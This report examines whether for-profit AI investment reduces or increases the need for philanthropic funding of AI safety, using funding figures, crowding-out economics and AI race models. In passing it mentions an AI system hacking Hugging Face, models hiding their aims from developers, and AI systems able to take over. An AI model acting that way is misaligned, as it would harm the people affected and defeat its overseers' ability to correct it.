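# Whether for-profit AI investment reduces or increases the need for philanthropic funding of AI safety

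## The question and the sums of money involved

AI safety work consists of research, testing, policy work and training people, all intended to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The companies that build AI, governments and philanthropic donors fund it, and the companies' share has grown very fast. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models (the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), run their own safety teams and attract far more commercial money than donors have given to the field. It is not settled whether this growth reduces or increases the need for philanthropic funding. A rich lab can pay for its own safety research, which saves donors the expense, but it can also build more powerful systems sooner and bid up the pay of the people who know how to study them.

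People often confuse the need for philanthropic funding with the amount of money donors have. An investment boom that creates work for safety researchers can also make their donors wealthier, so a charity may find it easier to raise money in the same year that more of the work depends on philanthropy. The two quantities therefore need to be named and calculated separately.

### What counts as investment, philanthropy and safety

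For-profit AI investment is money put into AI in the hope of a financial return. It includes venture capital, share sales, the revenue that labs spend on further research, and large technology companies' spending on data centres and chips. Much of it goes on compute, the computing power that labs use to train, study and run their models. Philanthropic funding is money that individuals or foundations give away with no financial return to themselves.

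Some funders are hard to classify as either corporate or philanthropic. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who gives what, lists it among the donors. The digest excludes two corporate commitments from its totals: computing power that the chip maker Nvidia values at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, and a $5 million research fund from the company Mercor. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, also invests in for-profit AI companies. By default it donates the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep financial interests out of its AI policy funding. A workable rule is to count a company's own grants as company spending and a foundation's grants as donations, regardless of where the foundation's wealth came from.

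"Safety" is the looser term. In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Seb Farquhar counted only organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, and excluded mainstream computer science on topics such as verification, even if it might prove relevant. McAleese (2023), in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, likewise covered only risks from advanced AI and excluded work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. McAleese cites a rough estimate that academic research, even after a heavy discount for being only loosely related, contributes about as much to AI safety as donors in the effective altruism movement do, so including it roughly doubles the size of the field.

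### Donors and the early field

Donors paid for much of AI safety before the labs grew large. In 2014 two research institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did almost all the work and together spent $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts. The total rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, when companies accounted for only about a quarter of it. Grants from the Future of Life Institute drove part of that growth. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, began making AI grants the same year. OpenAI also started in 2015, as a non-profit, and received about $137 million in donations over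 four years before restructuring in 2019 to raise investment on a scale that donors could not match. Much of that $137 million paid for building AI, so it is a poor measure of safety funding. By McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had put about $336 million into AI safety, and grants from all the main funds came to $111 million in 2024. About $10 million of the 2024 total came from a US government programme and about $13 million from funds set up by AI companies.

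### Commercial money and safety philanthropy in 2026

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and operating expenses of $17.5 billion, according to the company's securities filing as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Only $70 billion of that is due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, up nearly 50% in three months, but this figure comes from an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

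Much of this money goes to compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025.

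The technology companies that own most of the data centres spend even more. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had combined capital spending of over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before. The companies' guidance for the full year totals $720–740 billion. Fitzgerald is an analyst with a blog, but the figures used for Google, Amazon and Microsoft agree with those that Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, took from the earnings reports.

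Adding these figures together would count some spending twice, because labs rent capacity from the same companies that build the data centres. One machine can appear in both Amazon's capital spending and Anthropic's compute bill. Not all of the capital spending is for AI, either. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the quarter. The two labs' revenues are also hard to compare over time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic books the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI booked only a fifth until 2026.

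By comparison, Manifund expects the main safety funders to donate about $1.85 billion in 2026, up from about $0.57 billion in 2025. The 2026 sum probably overstates giving to AI safety. More than half of it is a $1 billion allocation by Coefficient Giving for all catastrophic risks, including AI. Another $250 million is Manifund's own estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June. The total also counts some money twice, when a large funder gives to a smaller one and when the smaller one passes it on, although Manifund thinks this makes little difference to the overall picture.

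Taken at face value, the figures put the four technology companies' capital spending for the year at roughly 400 times the donors' total. At their third-quarter pace, the companies spend $1.85 billion in less than a day.

That ratio gives a reasonable indication of who has the means to shape the technology, but it is a poor measure of how much safety work needs a donor. If Amazon built twice as many data centres to serve the same models to more customers, the ratio would rise sharply, while the research needed to make those models safe might hardly change. The ratio would also be the same whether a lab such as Anthropic devoted a tenth of its compute to safety or none, and that share matters far more to a donor than the lab's total spending. Some useful work is also cheap. Mike Kubzansky, who runs the philanthropic Omidyar Network, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that donors who fill well-chosen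 gaps can be effective with far smaller budgets than the companies have.

### Need, gap and the substitution rate

A better starting point is the work itself. Philanthropic need is the cost of worthwhile safety work that neither companies nor governments will pay for:

*need = (amount of work worth doing × cost per unit) − (substitution rate × company safety spending) − government spending*

The funding gap is what remains once donors have given:

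*gap = need − donations*

A negative gap is a surplus: donors have more money available than there is worthwhile work left for them to fund.

Most of the terms are ordinary budget items. The exception is the substitution rate, which is the share of a company's safety spending, from 0 to 1, that replaces work donors would otherwise have to fund. If a lab spends $1 million on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and publishes results that a non-profit would have spent $1 million to obtain, the rate for that spending is 1. The rate is 0 if the lab instead spends the money on a filter that suits only its own product and that no donor would have funded.

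Early estimates of the field's size implicitly made assumptions about this rate. McAleese valued the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, at what they would cost as non-profits. He multiplied the number of staff by the average wage, then doubled the result to cover overheads, which gave $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. Adding that sum to donors' grants as if the two were interchangeable implies a substitution rate of 1.

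The 2017 figures from AI Impacts suggest a lower rate. Several researchers had moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, and Farquhar noted that a lightly funded researcher who did so would cost roughly ten times as much in the estimates, though the effect on output might be smaller. If a company pays $300,000 for work that donors used to fund for $30,000, company safety spending rises by $300,000 but replaces $30,000 of donations, a rate of 0.1. Farquhar allowed that the same researcher might conceivably be ten times more valuable inside DeepMind, which would bring the rate back up to 1, and budgets alone are not enough to determine which rate is right.

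The rate must also differ from one kind of work to another. Outside checks on a lab's models are the clearest example, because part of their worth lies in the checker's independence. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) described a lack of trust in some evaluators because of their close ties to the industry. A lab that pays for more testing of its own models does little to restore that trust, however good the tests are.

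### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Before a period of growth, the safety work worth doing comes to 2,000 researcher-years at $300,000 each, for a total of $600 million. Companies spend $400 million on safety, half of it on work that donors would otherwise have funded, and governments spend $100 million. The need for philanthropic funding is therefore 600 − 200 − 100, or $300 million.

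Then the industry grows. More capable and more widely used models increase the work worth doing to 3,000 researcher-years, and competition for staff raises the price of a researcher-year to $400,000. Companies now spend $1 billion on safety. The last column of the table shows the result if the price and company spending had risen in the same way but the amount of work had not changed.

| | Before growth | After growth | After growth, same amount of work |
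|---|---|---|---|
| Work worth doing (researcher-years) | 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost per researcher-year | $300,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Total bill | $600m | $1,200m | $800m |
| Company safety spending × 0.5 | $200m | $500m | $500m |
| Government spending | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| **Need** | **$300m** | **$600m** | **$200m** |

Company spending on safety rose by $600 million, to two and a half times its earlier level, but the need for philanthropic funding still doubled. If the work required had stayed at 2,000 researcher-years, that need would have fallen by a third. The same increase in company spending is therefore consistent with for-profit investment either reducing or increasing the need for philanthropic funding.

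The change in need depends on the substitution rate, *s*. In millions of dollars, need is 500 − 400*s* before growth and 1,100 − 1,000*s* after it. With these numbers, growth increases need by 600 × (1 − *s*), so need rises at any rate below 1. If the work is held constant, need changes by 200 − 600*s* and falls whenever *s* is above one third. More generally, if government spending stays the same, company growth reduces need only when the part of the new company spending that replaces donors' work is larger than the increase in the total bill.

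Suppose donors had $200 million to give before the growth and $700 million after it, while the cost of the work that depends on them doubled from $300 million to $600 million. A $100 million gap would have become a $100 million surplus. Donor money would be plentiful even though the labs were leaving more work undone.

Even with a surplus of this kind, the work may not get done. Donors may not find enough people and organisations able to spend the money well. Some areas can also be underfunded when the field as a whole has enough money. For example, several funders may compete to support interpretability while an independent auditor has too little funding.

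### Four channels

Commercial growth can reach these sums by four routes, and the evidence has to settle the size of each.

Growth in AI investment relieves donors through company spending on safety. The amount of relief depends on how much labs spend on safety, including grants to outside groups, and on how much of that spending donors would otherwise have had to cover.

Growth can also change the amount of work required. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years, and argues that labs must outpace their competitors to earn a profit on it. The same article describes two developments that make auditing harder: models that reveal less about how they reach their answers, and agents deployed by the thousand. This suggests there will be more to study and check, but doesn't show how many researcher-years that would take. The amount of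 work "worth doing" will always depend partly on judgement about the risks.

The price of the work is easier to observe. Stella Biderman, head of the non-profit AI lab EleutherAI, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that its staff have tripled or quadrupled their pay by leaving for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A non-profit that has to match even part of that increase gets fewer researcher-years per dollar. Research that involves training or running large models also requires spending on compute.

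The last of the four routes is new donors, the only one that affects the funding gap without changing the need. Some of the industry's wealth goes to philanthropy through the OpenAI Foundation and pledges of lab shares. Nolan reported that Anthropic booked $2 billion of non-cash charges in its third quarter for a programme that matches its employees' donations. The donors' wealth alone does not determine how much of this money will go to AI safety, or how soon.

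## What economic theory predicts

### Why a company underpays for safety

Much safety research is a public good, meaning that it benefits people who did not pay for it. Suppose Anthropic finds and publishes a way to detect when a model is deceiving its user. OpenAI can use the method without paying Anthropic, and so can any business that buys either company's models. Anthropic will spend no more on such work than it expects to earn back, which is less than the work is worth to everyone. Many potential harms from AI also fall on third parties, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, so companies may have too little incentive to invest in reducing them. One of its examples is an AI system that can make intimate images of people without their consent, where the developer does not pay for the harm to the victims.

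A small model shows how large the underpayment can be. Let *T* be the dollars spent on safety work in a year, and let that work be worth *a*·ln(*T*) to society, where *a* is a fixed sum of money. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, since the next dollar is worth *a*/*T*. Society gains from extra spending until *T* = *a*, when the next dollar yields exactly one dollar of benefit.

Suppose a company captures a share *θ* of that value, because customers prefer reliable models and accidents bring lawsuits and bad publicity. The next dollar of safety spending is then worth *θa*/*T* to the company, which stops spending at *T* = *θa*, where that value falls to $1. With *a* = $10 billion and *θ* = 0.1, the company spends $1 billion and leaves a shortfall of $9 billion. At that point, another dollar of safety work would be worth $10 to society.

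Commercial growth raises *a* if it makes models more capable and more people depend on them, because safety work is then worth more. The shortfall is always (1 − *θ*)*a*, so if *a* doubles to $20 billion and *θ* stays the same, company spending and the shortfall both double. The shortfall would drop below the original $9 billion only if *θ* rose above 0.55.

| Value of safety work, *a* | Share the company captures, *θ* | Company spends | Shortfall |
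|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 0.10 | $1bn | $9bn |
| $20bn | 0.10 | $2bn | $18bn |
| $20bn | 0.30 | $6bn | $14bn |
| $20bn | 0.55 | $11bn | $9bn |
| $20bn | 0.70 | $14bn | $6bn |

In the third row, the company spends six times as much on safety as it did at the start, but the shortfall still grows by $5 billion. Faster growth in *a* raises the *θ* needed to reduce the shortfall. If *a* grew fivefold, *θ* would have to exceed 0.82 for the shortfall to fall below its starting level.

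These formulas do not include the company's revenue, so a lab that doubles its sales spends no more on safety unless the growth also changes *a* or *θ*. This follows from the assumption that the company maximises profit and can always raise money for profitable work. A lab short of cash might drop safety work that would have paid for itself, and new investment would then restore it. Growth could also raise *θ*, for instance if a lab sells agents to banks and could lose the contracts when an agent misbehaves. The numbers are invented, and both *a* and *θ* would be very hard to measure, so the model can show under what condition growth shrinks the shortfall, but not whether the industry meets that condition.

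Competition makes the underpayment worse for research that every lab can use. Suppose five labs each capture a tenth of the value. A single company that owned all five businesses would capture half the value and spend $5 billion. As rivals, the labs would stop spending once their combined total reached $1 billion, because beyond that no lab would earn back its next dollar. Investors who set up a sixth lab of the same kind would add nothing to that total. This problem doesn't apply to work on a lab's own product, such as a filter for its chatbot, because each lab has to buy its own.

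### A donor who funds the same work

Suppose a donor now pays for research identical to the company's. The company benefits equally whoever pays, so it still wants a total of *θa* and cuts its own budget by the amount the donor gives. A grant of $0.5 billion reduces company spending from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. The total stays at $1 billion, so the grant adds nothing to safety and raises the company's profit by $0.5 billion. Economists call it crowding out when one funder's money causes another to spend less on the same thing.

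The total rises only when the donor gives more than *θa*, the $1 billion that the company would spend without a donor. If the donor gives $1.5 billion, the company contributes nothing and the total rises by $0.5 billion. Closing the $9 billion gap to the $10 billion that society wants would therefore require the donor to give the full $10 billion.

A matching offer avoids the problem. If the donor pays a third of every safety dollar, the company's own cost per dollar of work drops to 67 cents, and it expands the total to $1.5 billion. The company still pays $1 billion, so the donor's $0.5 billion, which added nothing as a grant, now raises the total by its full amount. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review several such theoretical results, including a proof that when everyone contributes, small matching grants can make some people better off and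 nobody worse off. A donor who tried this with a lab would have to check what counted as safety work, because the lab would have a strong incentive to relabel projects it had already planned.

The crowding-out example is related to a general theorem that Peter Warr proved in 1983. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended the theorem in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). In their model, people divide their wealth between their own consumption and gifts to a public good. A small transfer of wealth among people who already give does not change the total amount of the public good, a property known as neutrality.

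Suppose Alice and Bob both give to the same cause, and $100 is moved from Alice to Bob. If Bob then gives $100 more and Alice gives $100 less, both consume as much as before and the cause receives the same total. Neither wants to change their gift further, because the total each prefers depends only on the sum of their own wealth and everyone else's gifts. That sum is unchanged for Alice, who has $100 less while others give $100 more, and for Bob, who has $100 more while others give $100 less. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) includes the corollary that if a government taxes givers a fixed amount and spends it on the public good, their private gifts fall by the full amount of the tax.

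The theorem is a weaker argument against safety grants than it looks, because it concerns money that moves among existing givers, whereas a foundation's grant is new money from the company's point of view. A person who received such a windfall would normally spend some of it on more of the public good, so crowding out would be incomplete. Crowding out is complete in the company example because of the assumption that a company cares only about profit and does not buy more safety just because it is richer.

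Neutrality also requires that everyone involved already contributes and keeps contributing. If labs spend nothing on a kind of work, they have no spending to cut when a donor funds it, so a grant adds its full amount to total funding for that work.

Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, showed that voluntary contributors typically provide too little of public goods overall, and in the wrong mix. Suppose half of the $10 billion of value comes from making models reliable in everyday use, and half from verifying that countries are keeping an agreement on AI. The company captures 30% of the value of reliability and 2% of the value of verification, so it spends $1.5 billion on reliability and $0.1 billion on verification. A $1 billion grant for reliability displaces an equal amount of company spending and adds nothing, while the same grant for verification displaces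 $0.1 billion and adds $0.9 billion.

### Warm glow and joint products

People don't always treat someone else's gift as a replacement for their own. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, Andreoni (1990) modelled donors who also give out of social pressure, guilt, sympathy or a "warm glow". Such donors will not cut their gifts by a full dollar when another person gives a dollar, so crowding out is incomplete. In this model, moving wealth from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones also raises total giving. Andreoni found incomplete crowding out among laboratory subjects too, in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*.

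A company can behave like a warm-glow donor without any emotional motive if its safety research is a joint product, meaning that it yields both private profit and public benefit. Engineers who study how their own model fails may write a paper that everyone can use, and they also learn how to repair that model. A grant to a university can fund a substitute for the paper, but not for what the engineers learn by doing the work.

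The company model can include this by adding a benefit *b*·ln(*g*) that only the company's own spending produces, where *g* is what the company spends and *d* is what the donor gives. The company then chooses *g* to maximise *θa*·ln(*g* + *d*) + *b*·ln(*g*) − *g*. Without a donor it spends *θa* + *b*, which can stay at $1 billion to keep the comparison fair. If a fifth of that sum comes from *b*, a grant of $0.5 billion adds about $0.15 billion of work. If half does, the grant adds $0.31 billion. If all of it does, the grant adds the full $0.5 billion.

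Joint products therefore give the company a reason to pay for safety and make it less likely to stop paying when a donor starts funding it. The second effect disappears if the donor's research produces something the company can put straight into its product, such as a better training method, because the grant then supplies the private benefit as well.

Theory alone doesn't settle how much crowding out to expect. Barbieri and Malueg extended the 1986 model to contributors with private information and found that crowding out could be one for one, less, or more. The assumption of private information fits donors and labs fairly well, because they seldom know each other's plans.

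### Two equilibria

A broader version of the crowding-out argument has circulated in the effective altruism community since September 2026. It describes two equilibria, one commercial and one political.

A profit-maximizing lab funds safety work until spending another dollar on it would bring in only as much as spending that dollar on capability research, which makes models more powerful. If a donor pays for safety work that the lab would have funded anyway, the lab can spend the money it saves elsewhere, probably mostly on capabilities. On this view, such a grant achieves roughly nothing and may do slight harm. The harm could be larger when the results are public, because every lab that uses them saves money.

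The political equilibrium depends on visible warning signs. When an AI system hacked the company Hugging Face, the incident alarmed companies and gave politicians something concrete to worry about. Alarm leads to more safety effort, which reduces incidents, and then the alarm fades and effort declines. This feedback keeps effort near the level that seems adequate given what people can see, which may be far below what is needed. Research that prevents visible incidents may therefore only replace safety effort that those incidents would have prompted.

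The argument still favours funding ambitious alignment research that would be useful only with much more capable systems, ways to verify a treaty on AI, and policy advocacy. Labs have little commercial reason to pay for any of these, and none of them hides warning signs. Companies may respond to advocacy by lobbying more, but they would at least have to spend money to do so.

The commercial half of the argument restates the identical-work model, so it holds under the same conditions. The lab must have been planning to do the same work, must do less of it once the grant arrives, and must get no special benefit from doing it in-house. Interpretability is a disputed case. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one contributor maintains that companies would probably have pursued it without any AI safety movement, since customers don't want a black box.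 That is plausible for as much interpretability as customers want. But a company can reassure a bank that a model gives sensible reasons for refusing a loan without understanding the model well enough to establish that it isn't hiding its aims from its developers.

Philanthropic funding can be useful even when a lab would eventually do the same work, because it can produce the result sooner. If a donor pays for a result in 2027 that a lab would have reached in 2029, the grant provides two more years of protection, and those may be the years when protection matters most. Counting only which research eventually gets done would leave out this benefit.

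Openness also matters, because a lab can keep its findings secret, while a donor can insist on publication. Public research saves a lab money only if the lab would otherwise have paid for the work. If only one of five labs would have done the research, and would have kept it secret, publication saves that lab money and gives the other four a method they would not have had.

Some companies may also value safety for its own sake. In the two-equilibria argument, saving Anthropic money is a benefit rather than a cost if Anthropic would spend the savings on something good. A company that values safety this way has a large *b* in the joint-product formula. Donors can't easily tell it from a company that does the same research for its reputation, because both might spend exactly $1 billion without a grant and act differently once they received one.

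The thermostat half of the argument, that incidents prompt more safety effort, can be tested with a little algebra. Let *R* be the safety effort that would prevent all visible incidents and *T* the actual effort, and suppose incidents rise in proportion to the shortfall, *R* − *T*. If companies and governments respond with *r* dollars of effort for each dollar of shortfall, a donor's extra dollar raises total effort by 1/(1 + *r*) dollars. That is 50 cents if *r* = 1 and 20 cents if *r* = 4. The offset would be complete only if the public tolerated a fixed number of incidents and kept demanding more effort until incidents fell back to that number. Real politics is slower and more erratic than this, a caveat the argument already includes. It also includes a second caveat, that the mechanism stops working once AI systems are able to take over, because a failure at that stage no longer serves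 as a warning.

Acting on the thermostat view has a further drawback. Donors who held back useful research so that incidents could accumulate would be accepting certain harm to the people affected, in the hope that others would interpret the incidents correctly and respond in time.

The claim that grants achieve little when they fund work similar to what AI labs do holds only if a lab would have done the work at about the same time and published it, and if it makes no difference who does it. Independent testing of a lab's models doesn't meet the last condition, because part of its value comes from the tester's independence from the lab.

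### Investment that raises the risk

In the models so far, companies take *a*, the value of safety work, as given. In race models, competition between companies determines how dangerous the technology is, so investment can increase the amount of safety work worth doing.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between teams.

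Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the cut gains it *εse*/*μ*. The cost is extra danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to *ε*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if *μ* is at least *en*.

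With *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears. Information usually raises the risk. For example, when two teams with *e* = 1 know their own capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%.

The effect of more investment in this model depends on what the money does. Funding new labs raises *n*, which increases the danger. Making computing power decisive raises *μ*, which lowers the danger because a lab then gains little by skimping on precautions. The model also has no role for most safety donors, because it treats safety as a precaution that slows a team down and includes no research that could reduce that delay. A donor could help only by reducing enmity or the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*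 (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. Firms in the model therefore have more reason to be careful than firms whose accidents hurt only other people.

In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race however large the shared catastrophe is, provided that being first brings a large enough advantage. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option even at the highest level of private risk, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. Participants in an experiment have far less at stake than executives at an AI lab, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

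Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams choose once, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that advance over time and watch each other. If each firm sees at once when its rival stops, both stop by a definite point, though competition may lead them to go further than a monopolist would. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection does not always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. But when detection is fast enough, stopping becomes self-enforcing. This supports one of the exceptions in the two-equilibria argument, since ways to verify that a rival has stopped would benefit everyone but earn their inventor very little.

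### How much of the benefit racing takes back

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models such a race numerically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model follows three labs through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute goes to capability research. Safety knowledge builds up over time and lowers the danger of every later step, so delay has value. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts all later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. This gives some support to the argument from speed, because a safety result that arrives a year early reduces the hazard at every stage that follows.

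Racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. The outcomes differ because racing labs require a larger reduction in hazard before they accept each month of delay. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%, enough to offset postponed income. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3%. Of that, 0.25 points offset postponed income, 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed creates, and the remaining 7.5 points come from the risk of losing the commercial prize to a rival.

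Investment affects the race in this model through the size of the prize. By Gan's formula, doubling the prize while the rest of each lab's value stayed the same would raise the required benefit from 8.3% to about 10.8% a month. The labs would then race as fast as the model allows and finish in under 15 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe.

Gan's most useful result for donors is that more productive safety research still lowers risk after labs respond by racing faster. If each month of safety research yields 25% more knowledge, the risk falls from 75% to 63% at the labs' original speed. The labs then move more compute into capability research because the danger is lower, which raises the risk to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, this response cancelled 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk, so a donor who makes safety research more productive keeps roughly two-thirds to three-quarters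 of the benefit. In the identical-work model, by contrast, crowding out is complete. Requiring every lab to raise the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only to 54%, again because the labs speed up. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as a scenario, so the resulting percentages are not forecasts. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their compute into research, and this choice partly determines the finding that the prize matters most. Removing the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed before the other force, but only 39% if it is removed second. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest would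 lead racing labs to put half their compute into research.

### Who should give up the compute

A lab that wants to do more safety research has to take compute from something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether that compute should come from serving paying customers or from capability research. The baseline lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. A regulator minimises the chance of catastrophe, subject to limits on delay and on lost customer services.

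Taking compute from customers immediately reduces the services they receive but doesn't change the pace of progress. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives. It also prolongs exposure to the dangers of existing models and delays the benefits of the finished technology. At the point Gan examines, a unit of compute taken from research reduces hazard by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. The better source depends on how much is lost through the delay, which in turn depends on how much of the compute customers can use once the research is over. If they can use more than 63.5% of it, the compute should come only from customers. Below that, some should also come from capability research.

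If the extra compute for safety comes from customers' share and all shares stay constant over time, safety rises from 5% to nearly 15% of compute and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Concentrating the safety work early, when compute is scarcer and customers lose less by giving it up, lowers the chance to 51%. If customers could use no more than their original 45% of compute at the end, the best constant split would also cut capability research to about 41%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 55%.

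Whether extra safety compute should come from capability research or customer services depends on uncertain assumptions. At the baseline limit on lost services, it should come from research if research initially uses more than 64% of compute, however much compute customers can use. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that on those figures the extra safety compute should come from research. However, the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could still be under 64%. The conclusion can also reverse depending on the value one chooses to place on extra customer services.

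Gan's allocation model has one lab, no donors and no rivals that react. It measures customers' losses in an index of services, so it does not give the cost of the change in dollars. As a rough estimate, ten percentage points of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 is nearly $1 billion, or about $4 billion a year, for that lab alone. That is more than twice what Manifund expects all the main safety donors to give in 2026. Only the labs or a regulator can make a shift of that size, because donors could not afford it.

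Donors could pay for the knowledge needed to design and enforce a rule on safety compute. Such a rule works only if someone can tell safety research from capability research, and some safety research also makes models more capable. Gan compared how much a regulator would gain from resolving different uncertainties before setting a rule. If customers can use all the freed compute, a regulator who does not know whether safety work also advances capability could choose a rule that leaves the risk of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed choice would. Resolving that uncertainty eliminated this worst-case increase, while learning whether safety research was unproductive did not reduce it.

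## Crowding-out measured in charities and research

Nobody appears to have measured crowding out in AI safety funding. The closest evidence comes from a large funder, Coefficient Giving, which reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of its grants. For these groups, a dollar from another funder can allow Good Ventures to give about one more, which is crowding in, the reverse of crowding out. This may not apply to company money, because a group that values its independence from the labs might not want any money from Anthropic.

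Economists have measured crowding out in other fields, mostly for government grants to charities and public spending on research. In AI safety, a lab's spending may lead donors to give less, or a donor's grant may lead a lab to spend less. The research on charities is mainly relevant to how donors react to labs, and the research on medicine to how labs react to donors.

### Government grants to charities

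*Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) used the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002. The charities worked in housing, food, employment and other social services, and received on average $787,000 a year in donations and $905,000 in government grants.

Andreoni and Payne estimated that an extra dollar of government grants reduced donations by about 76 cents. They used changes in grants related to the seniority of a state's members of Congress, which should have no direct effect on how generous its residents are. In the raw data, each extra dollar of grants went with 2.5 cents more in donations, but this comparison is misleading because the same events can raise both. After a hurricane, for instance, governments and private donors both give more.

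Nearly all of the fall in donations happened because charities cut back on fundraising once they had a grant. Managers often dislike fundraising, and watchdogs mark charities down for spending too much on it. Each dollar spent on fundraising brought in about $5.64, so even a small cut lost charities several times what it saved.

| Effect of a $1,000 government grant | Change |
|---|---|
| Charity's spending on fundraising | −$141 |
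| Donations lost because of reduced fundraising | −$798 |
| Donors' direct response to the grant | +$41 |
| Total donations | −$757 |
| Money available for the charity's work | +$384 |

The 76-cent estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 18 cents to $1.34, and the estimate changes with the choice of charities. Leaving out one type of charity at a time gives results between 55 and 77 cents. Adding environmental charities raises the estimate to $1.26, but excluding the groups that protect natural resources brings it back down to 72 cents. The share of the effect due to fundraising is more stable, at 72% or more in every version.

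Most earlier studies had found crowding out close to zero, but many did not correct for the hurricane problem. When Payne corrected for it in an earlier paper, the estimate rose from about zero to about 50%. *Government support and charitable donations*, a meta-analysis, found that about two-thirds of previous estimates showed lower donations where government support was higher. The results depend heavily on study design.

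The closest parallel in AI safety is a lab's grant to an outside group. A non-profit that receives $1 million from OpenAI might send fewer proposals to foundations that year, even if the foundations were willing to give as much as before. If the American estimates applied, the non-profit would lose $757,000 in donations and save $141,000 on fundraising, leaving it with $616,000 less from donors to spend.

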